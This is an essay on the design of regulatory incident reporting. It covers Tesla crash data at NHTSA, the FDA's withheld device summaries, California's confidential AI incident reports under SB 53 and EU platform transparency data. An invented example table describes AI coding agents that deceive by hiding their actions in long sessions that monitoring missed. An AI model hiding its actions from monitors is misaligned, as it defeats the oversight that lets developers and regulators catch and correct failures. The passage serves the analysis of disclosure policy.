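Electrek's journalists used the fields that Tesla cannot redact to identify the crashes in its fatal reports. For each report, they searched local news for a crash that matched the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed and time, then checked that no other crash that month matched. By 15 October 2026 they had linked nine fatal crashes to reports of driver assistance, which the original coverage of the crashes had not mentioned. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

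In a large city, a matching time of day is convincing only if the vehicle and circumstances also fit. If a city has four unrelated fatal crashes in a month, each equally likely to happen at any time of day, the chance that at least one falls within half an hour of the time in the report is 1 − (23/24)⁴, or about 16%. Electrek also treats the reported time as universal time, but NHTSA's definitions, written for an earlier version of the order, call it local time. Anyone repeating the work would need to check which one Tesla used.

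Journalists can match only crashes that made the news in enough detail, so nine matches don't give a crash rate or even a total. The method can reveal missing reports, however. Electrek noticed that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, had no federal entry, and the entry appeared in NHTSA's next release. NHTSA (2025) also opened an audit to find out why some of Tesla's reports had come late and whether others were still missing. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

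These redactions hide potentially useful evidence without reliably protecting privacy. NHTSA removes the day, the street address and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number to protect people's privacy, but journalists could still identify the dead. The fields that might explain why they died were also redacted.

### Medical-device summaries that doctors couldn't see

For about two decades, the FDA ran a reporting programme that kept much more from the public. Alternative summary reporting, which ended in 2019, let makers of about 100 kinds of medical device send periodic summaries of certain injuries and malfunctions instead of individual reports. The FDA intended it for problems it already understood, which was sensible because officials learn very little from yet another report of a familiar fault.

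But the summaries didn't appear in MAUDE, the public database that doctors and researchers use to look up problems with devices. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the separate system since 2016. For surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the separate system had nearly 10,000 malfunctions. Outsiders could therefore see less than 1% of the total.

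A surgeon whose stapler jammed during an operation could search the public database, find few similar cases and reasonably conclude that the failure was rare. Researchers comparing staplers with other devices would have made the same mistake, because nothing in the database showed that reports were missing. Even one line, such as "9,900 further malfunctions reported separately", would have warned them not to trust the count.

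The FDA closed the programme within months of the article and released its old data, which covered about 5.7 million incidents since 1999. The release corrected the totals but couldn't provide detailed accounts of the incidents, because the summaries had consisted mainly of codes. This is a worse loss than Tesla's redactions, because NHTSA holds the withheld text and could still publish it, whereas the FDA never received full narratives for most of these events.

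Under the replacement, which began in 2018, manufacturers can still bundle similar malfunctions into quarterly reports, but they must report deaths and serious injuries individually. The public database includes the bundles and lists the number of events in each. People can still undercount malfunctions, because a bundle of 500 is a single row, but they can now use the event numbers to get the correct total.

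### California's anonymous annual report

California has chosen much stricter secrecy for incidents involving the most capable AI models. The text of SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, exempts every critical safety incident report from the state's public-records law, so a journalist can't request even a redacted copy. It also exempts whistleblower reports and developers' summaries of risks from internal use.

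The state's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't require them to share anything, and it doesn't provide access for researchers. It also doesn't clearly allow them to send a report to New York's regulator or the EU's AI Office, either of which may be investigating the same model.

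The public will depend mainly on a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information", which the office must produce from 1 January 2027. Anonymizing this information is difficult because California has only a handful of frontier developers. The invented example below has five, and each row adds a detail to the one above.

| What the state publishes | Developers that fit | What the other developers learn |
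|---|---|---|
| There were three critical safety incidents | 5 of 5 | Almost nothing |
| Two involved deception and one loss of control | 5 of 5 | Which kinds of failure occurred |
| Both deceptions involved coding agents used inside the company | 3 of 5 | Where to look |
| The agents hid their actions in sessions longer than 48 hours, which the monitoring didn't cover | 1 of 5 | What to fix |

Only one of the five companies has said publicly that it runs agents for so long, so the last row identifies it as clearly as naming it would. If the state releases only the first row, nobody can tell whether the three incidents were unrelated or came from a flaw shared by three companies, which would justify warning the whole industry.

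Statistical offices often deal with this problem by hiding any number below a threshold, such as five. If there were only three incidents in a year, that rule would hide every count. Publishing only the total would still reveal some information, because a developer that had two of the three incidents could work out that a rival had the third.

The total will also be hard to interpret. It covers incidents that the office has reviewed, and the office must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public. The law also lets the office accept a federal reporting regime as a substitute, even if companies in that regime report nothing to California. If it did, the state's count could fall without any change in safety. The annual report should therefore give the number of reports received, the number reviewed and the number of developers using a federal substitute, none of which would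 identify a company.

### What companies have good reason to withhold

Trade secrets are the most common argument for confidentiality. NHTSA's rules accept it for some data, including tyre makers' warranty claims. In the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency's chief counsel protects these claims because publishing them would probably cause substantial competitive harm. An AI incident report might reveal how a company trains its models or how a customer uses them. But a trade secret rarely takes up a whole report, and companies usually don't need to reveal one to say that a filter failed or a car reversed into a pole.

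Security is a better reason to restrict access in many AI cases, at least until the developer has fixed the safeguard that failed. The danger of disclosure usually shrinks after the fix, but some methods of bypassing safeguards work on several companies' models and remain dangerous for longer.

Companies also argue that people write more openly when they don't expect their words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Similarly, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, the chief counsel also found that releasing the warranty data would make such information harder to obtain in future. In US aviation, pilots voluntarily report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing the reports. This works partly because there are thousands of pilots, which makes it hard to tell who wrote a report.

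The argument that publicity discourages reporting is weaker when reporting is compulsory, because a company can't lawfully stay silent. But a company worried about publicity can still write less. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement", so two vague sentences could comply. A regulator that wants to publish more should therefore require specific facts in the full report.

### Narrower ways to keep secrets

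The simplest improvement is to make companies claim confidentiality separately for each field or passage and give a reason each time, so that they can't withhold a whole report with one claim. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about its new Cybercab and that the public version of the answers contained no information. With separate claims, Tesla would have had to justify withholding each answer.

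Officials also have to judge companies' confidentiality claims. NHTSA's redaction mark shows only that a company has made a claim, not that the agency has accepted it. If Tesla claimed all three fields in 4,000 reports, officials would have 12,000 decisions to make. At ten minutes each, these would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Deciding once for each type of field would be quicker. For example, the agency could decide that a plain "yes" or "no" about approved operating conditions is never confidential. That would occasionally expose something sensitive, so companies should be able to ask for an exception.

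Confidentiality should also expire by default. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) already requires a company that asks NHTSA for confidentiality to state how long it should last. The 2014 edition protects a car maker's production forecasts only until production for that model year ends. Software versions could be treated similarly, because competitors gain little from learning which version a car ran two years ago. But officials would have to track the expiry dates and consider requests for extensions, and victims and customers would still have to wait for the information.

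A regulator can often publish a substitute for the withheld fact straight away. It could replace each software version with a code, such as "version K", and use that code for the same version in every report. The public would then learn whether the cars in Lake Mary and Mesa ran the same version without learning which one. Competitors might work out some codes from the dates, but Tesla owners can already see the version number on their cars' screens.

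| Information | Reason to protect it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Software or model version | Competitors could track progress | A consistent code now, the real name after a year |
| What the system did | It may include a trade secret | The narrative, with a reason for each deleted phrase |
| How someone got past a safeguard | Others could copy the method | The type of failure now, details once they are safe to publish |
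| Exact date and place | Privacy | Month and region |
| Number of reports withheld | None | The exact number |

Whoever writes these public versions is likely to make mistakes. If the company writes them, officials should compare at least a sample with the originals. If the regulator writes them, the work may take time away from investigations.

Vetted researchers can read thousands of narratives to look for a cause that no code covers, which a public summary doesn't allow. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms. For incident reports, a regulator could use reading rooms like those proposed for dangerous test transcripts, and let researchers take away only results that officials have checked. This takes staff time, risks leaks and excludes people who don't meet the criteria. The campaigning news site whose journalists found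 the link between nine deaths and driver assistance might never have gained approval. Research access should therefore supplement public data, and the companies shouldn't choose the researchers.

Regulators can also publish causes without publishing the reports. In an earlier investigation of Tesla crashes, NHTSA released a table that listed each crash's type, such as striking something in the car's path, along with the model, month and state. Independent investigators can publish more detail about a single crash. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Katy, Texas, its driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The National Transportation Safety Board found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026). Publishing that finding corrected a false impression that would have hurt Tesla.

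California could use this approach to reduce its problem with small numbers. The office could publish the yearly count in one place and its lessons in another, without dates or company names. A lesson such as "Monitoring should cover agent sessions of any length" would tell every developer what to fix, and it needn't reveal who had the incident, especially if the office also included lessons from research and incidents elsewhere. But readers couldn't use such a list to compare companies, and the affected developer's customers wouldn't know to ask questions. If customers are still at risk, the state should have the developer warn them directly, even if that makes the developer's identity public.

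## Testing whether a format works, and what it costs

A regulator can find many of a format's faults before any company has to use it. This requires a collection of past incidents and a few people who had no part in drafting the form. After launch, the regulator can compare the reports with evidence that the companies didn't choose.

### Paired cases from real incidents

The drafters should first list the decisions that the reports will support. An AI incident office might have four: order a company to withdraw a version, warn other users, ask for more information, or close the case. For each pair of decisions, the drafters need at least one pair of similar incidents, one calling for each decision. With k decisions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four decisions need at least six pairs of incidents and eight need at least 28. The drafters then apply the two-case test to each pair of incidents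 by checking whether the form produces different records for them.

Drafters should use real incidents where they can, because people who invent both the form and the cases tend to invent cases the form can handle. They should also set aside about a third of the cases until the form is nearly finished, because a form adjusted until it distinguishes the cases in 20 familiar pairs may still fail on a new pair.

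Company staff should fill in the trial forms from raw records and within the real deadline. A drafter who already knows that the model change caused the heart attack will mention it in the narrative, but a tired compliance officer on day two might leave it out.

### Do two people choose the same code?

Officials can only count coded answers if different people give the same event the same code. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes. That is acceptable for a public archive, but a regulator comparing companies needs one scheme that people apply consistently.

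To test this, two people independently code the same incidents. In this invented example, they answer "Did the system respond properly to what it received?" for 100 incidents.

| | Second coder: properly | Second coder: badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: properly** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **First coder: badly** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 cases. Because both chose "properly" most of the time, they would often have agreed even if they had assigned their answers at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this chance agreement.

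1. The observed agreement is pₒ = (80 + 5) / 100 = 0.85.
2. The agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.78.
3. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often want at least 0.6 or 0.8, although these cut-offs are only conventions. The low value here reflects a real problem. An official would most want to find the cases answered "badly", but of the 20 cases where at least one coder gave that answer, the coders agreed on only five.

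The drafters should then ask the coders to explain the 15 disagreements. If most involve models that followed a bad instruction, the form needs a rule for that situation. A second pair of coders should test the new wording, since the first pair will have discussed the answers.

The estimate is also rough because there are so few "badly" cases. The 95% range around 0.31 runs from about 0 to 0.6, so the test should include extra "badly" cases. Even with a high kappa, the codes can be wrong. Two coders who had read only Anthropic's July account of its security-test incidents might both have coded the models as responding properly, and by September both would have turned out to be wrong.

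### Deciding from the report alone

In the last trial before launch, one group of officials sees only the completed forms, another sees the full files, and both decide what to do about the same 40 incidents. Suppose the officials with full files order a withdrawal in 12 cases and those with only the forms order one in 11. If only eight cases appear on both lists, the form led officials to miss four dangerous versions and withdraw three others unnecessarily, even though the totals nearly match.

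For each missed case, the drafters should ask which fact would have changed the decision. If three of the four officials needed the date of the last model change, the form needs that field. An official who would have called the company hasn't necessarily failed, if the company could have answered in time.

Two officials with full files should also judge the same cases separately. If they agree on only 34 of the 40, the regulator can't expect people with a short form to do much better.

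### Checking reports against records

Once companies start filing, the easiest check is to count blank fields, which would have exposed the missing locations in the FDA's device reports. But a company can fill in every field and still provide almost no information, so officials should also look at how often it gives the same answer.

An official should check a random sample of reports against the underlying records. For each sampled report, the official reads the logs and fills in the form again without looking at the company's answers. If the two versions match for all of 60 randomly chosen reports, the official can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the company's reports contain an error that this check would reveal.

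This finds false or careless reports, but it can't find missing ones. To find those, the official has to start with a random sample of logs, complaints or repair records and check whether each reportable event led to a report. NHTSA writes in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from consistently identifying crashes in which its Full Self-Driving software was engaged. NHTSA thinks Tesla may have under-reported crashes as a result, which could happen even if every report Tesla filed was accurate.

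Outside sources also help because the company doesn't control them. Electrek, for example, compared Tesla's reports with local news, and a regulator could do the same with police, hospital or insurance records.

### Tesla's late crash reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit (AQ25002) of crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. NHTSA said that many arrived in a single batch and others on a rolling basis.

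NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 reports. For each one, NHTSA asked for the date Tesla received notice of the crash. The reporting deadline runs from that date, so a long gap between crash and report doesn't prove that Tesla broke the rules. NHTSA also asked about the field that records how Tesla learned of a crash, where some entries read "Other: Internal Data Process Review".

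That field distinguishes two failures that would have the same crash date and filing date. If Tesla found a crash only when it searched old data, its detection system had failed, and the remedy is to fix the system and search for more missed crashes. If employees already knew about the crash, someone failed to pass the report on.

A Tesla using Full Self-Driving was in a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, and the company reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, NHTSA says, Tesla began developing an update to the system that detects when the cameras can't see well. In October 2024, crash reports filed under the order led NHTSA to investigate that system, according to the agency's record of the investigation. Reporting the fatal crash earlier might have brought the investigation forward, but several crashes prompted it, and the public documents don't show when Tesla first learned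 of the fatal one.

NHTSA changed its questions partway through the audit. In September, it asked for a list of reportable crashes that Tesla knew about from customers' claims but had not reported. In the revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on 10 October, it instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data don't support. It also asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people and was covered in *The Independent*. The new questions may be easier to answer, but an explanation of Tesla's policy is much less useful than a list of the missing crashes.

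Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity", arguing partly that it reveals how Tesla identifies and investigates incidents. CBT News, a trade publication for car dealers, has since listed the inquiry among several federal probes of the company. No finding, penalty or closing document had come to light by early December 2026, so the public still doesn't know how many of the 123 reports were late.

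Regulators should publish every company's reporting delays, but they need to wait before judging recent months because some reports won't have arrived yet. If one report in ten takes half a year to arrive, the latest monthly count will be about 10% too low, and a company with slow reporting will seem to be getting safer. Regulators can avoid this by comparing each month's crashes after the same waiting period, such as 12 months.

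### When two official records disagree

The EU's Digital Services Act lets outsiders compare two records of the same decisions. Since September 2023, large online platforms have had to send a "statement of reasons" to a public database whenever they remove or restrict content. The form has a yes/no field for whether software detected the content and another field for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The platforms also publish periodic transparency reports with totals for these decisions.

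In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million statements that eight social media companies submitted to the database in its first 100 days. TikTok coded 92% of its decisions as involving automation at both stages, while X coded none of its decisions as involving automation at either. Some of this difference may be real, but X also coded 99.8% of the content it moderated as "synthetic media", a category meant for things like AI-generated images, which gives reason to doubt its answers. Counting blank fields would not have revealed this problem.

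Meta's two records were also hard to reconcile. In its transparency report, the company said software had automatically removed 98% of the content taken down on Instagram. In the database, it coded none of Instagram's decisions as "fully automated". Trujillo and colleagues found that the figures are consistent only if one ignores the difference between partial and full automation. The two sources cover mostly different months, but Instagram is unlikely to have stopped making fully automated decisions just as the database opened.

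The European Commission might have caught this in a trial by asking each platform to code the same 50 decisions. If Meta had called a decision "partially automated" and TikTok had called it "fully automated", that would have shown that the form needed a clearer definition. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and statistical study of the database, concludes that its structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion.

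Later comparisons also found large differences in simple counts. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared the number of terminated Instagram accounts given in each source.

| Reporting period | Instagram's transparency report | Database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 41% lower |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 30% lower |
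| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | 28% higher |

The first period isn't comparable because the database opened only days before the period ended. If the only problem were that Instagram failed to send some decisions to the database, the database figure should be lower in every other period. In the fourth period it is higher, which suggests that the two sources count different things or assign the same decisions to different dates. Instagram's report refers to "account terminations" and its database entries to "account restrictions", which could be a broader group. Sekwenz and colleagues also report that Instagram produced some of its database entries afterwards from logs, rather than directly from its moderation system.

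The comparison reveals a problem but can't show which figure is right. An auditor would have to check a few hundred accounts from each source against Instagram's own records to find out.

Even one report can be hard to check. Instagram's first report gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but its listed categories added up to only 4.9 million. The total included "other violations", according to its label, so the gap wasn't necessarily an arithmetic error. Spam probably explains much of it, because spam had no line in the first report and accounted for most removals in the next.

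In November 2024, the Commission adopted common templates for transparency reports in Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 (cited in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, 2026). According to Sekwenz and colleagues, the new rules require totals to equal the sum of their categories, prohibit double-counting and link the report's fields to the database's keywords. These changes should make future comparisons easier, but not if platforms apply the keywords differently. Neither Instagram's risk assessment nor its independent audit confirmed that the platform used the links systematically.

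### What crash reports cost

Every extra field and report takes someone's time. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) puts figures on this for its crash-reporting order.

| | Companies | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Time per report | 2 hours | 15 minutes for most, 2 hours for a quarter of them |
| Total per year, for 9,574 reports and updates | 19,208 hours | 6,582 hours |
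| Labour cost per year | $2.4 million | $0.7 million |

The total averages about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies, but few are near that figure. If Tesla keeps filing about 85% of the driver-assistance reports, it will spend roughly 6,300 hours a year on them, and the other 42 companies in that group will spend about 26 hours each.

NHTSA's previous estimate was 31,319 hours, so the 2025 changes appear to save 12,111 hours a year, worth about $1.5 million at the agency's average labour cost. Removing whole categories of work saved 5,639 of those hours. The remaining 6,472 reflect real cuts, better estimates and companies' greater experience, which lets them write the same report faster without losing any evidence. NHTSA doesn't separate these three effects.

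These figures are also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the same document, NHTSA gives the decrease as 30,220.5 hours. It also tells companies that the form takes about 30 minutes, although its calculation uses two hours. At 30 minutes per form, the yearly total would be about 4,800 hours instead of 19,208.

### What was lost per hour saved?

Nobody can calculate this from the published figures, because NHTSA doesn't say how many reports it gave up or how many of them had been useful. It says it kept the types of report that had most informed its safety reviews, so it probably has some of this information.

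As a rough estimate, if all 110 companies filed a nil report every month, they would file 1,320 a year. At 15 minutes each, the reports would take 330 hours and cost about $42,000. Even at two hours each, they would take 2,640 hours, and the actual totals would be lower because many companies have crashes to report. This time and expense seem reasonable for knowing which companies have stopped checking.

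For crash reports, NHTSA could review investigations that succeeded and check which of the original reports its current rules would still require, starting with the visibility investigation. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine relevant crashes in that investigation. Seven had reports under the order, and none came from drivers' complaints to the agency. Five of the seven involved no recorded injury or death. Under the current rules, those five would need a report only if an airbag opened or the car struck someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and the public summary doesn't show whether either happened.

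This exercise needs a record of which reports led to action. NHTSA already lists the report numbers behind some investigations, and a regulator could add one field to its own database to record whether officials responded to each report with nothing, a call, an investigation or a recall. Suppose companies spend 4,000 hours a year reporting on a category that leads to four investigations. That is 1,000 hours per investigation, or about $126,000 at NHTSA's average rate, which is cheap if one of the investigations prevents a death. A category that never leads to action may be worth dropping, unless officials use it to calculate rates or spot missing reports.

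### Would regulators read the extra detail?

Regulators may not have enough staff to read longer reports. NHTSA's 6,582 hours of screening would occupy nearly four full-time analysts, not counting any investigation that follows. Platforms submitted almost 1.5 billion statements to the EU database in its first 100 days. One person reading a statement every second, without sleeping, would need 47 years to get through them.

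Regulators could limit the workload by requiring a short first report and keeping the right to demand the full evidence file. Suppose a full file takes a company 20 hours to prepare. Requiring one with each of NHTSA's 9,574 reports and updates would take about 191,000 hours a year, ten times the current burden. If the agency kept the two-hour report and demanded the full file for 5% of them, the total would be about 28,800 hours, less than the agency's estimate for the old rules. Companies would have to preserve the records for every event because they wouldn't know which files the agency might request.

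Officials should choose some of that 5% at random. If they request files only for reports that look serious, a company can avoid scrutiny by making its reports look less serious.

Adding fields can also produce more boilerplate, and there is some evidence of this in the EU database. About 83% of YouTube's statements had a keyword, but it was always "other", because YouTube hadn't finished matching its own categories to the database's. Only three of 16 large platforms filled in the optional field for the content's language. Trujillo and colleagues left the free-text fields out of their analysis after a brief look suggested that these fields wouldn't help answer their questions. This doesn't prove that a shorter form would have produced better answers, since YouTube might have chosen "other" there too. During the first months, a regulator should return boilerplate answers and ask for the missing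 detail. If nearly everyone still gives the same answer after a year and no official has used it, the regulator should remove the field.

Companies also learn to tailor their reports to the form. Apple's new way of counting disengagements improved its figures far more than better cars plausibly could have. A company may also choose the easiest way to fill in the form. The EU form lets a platform list several restrictions on the same content, but all eight social media companies listed only one each time. Checking randomly chosen reports against the underlying records makes the form harder to exploit, because polished wording can't hide a mismatch with the logs. The regulator can also change a few questions each year, although it should keep the main ones so that it can compare years.

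Demanding detail may discourage companies from reporting. According to CBT News, Tesla told NHTSA that overlapping requests increase the risk of incomplete or lower-quality answers. Tesla was asking for more time, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the claim is plausible. Companies had told NHTSA much the same about the old one-day deadline. These complaints concern the quality of reports and don't show that longer forms lead companies to report fewer events.

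A regulator that supervises a few hundred hospitals could randomly assign half of them to a long first report and half to a short one, then compare how many incidents each group reports per million patients. It should also check a sample of hospital records in both groups, because a low count could mean fewer incidents or less reporting. California has too few frontier developers for such a trial, but it could compare each developer's reports before and after a change of form. The developer would probably have released new models by then, which could also change what it reports.
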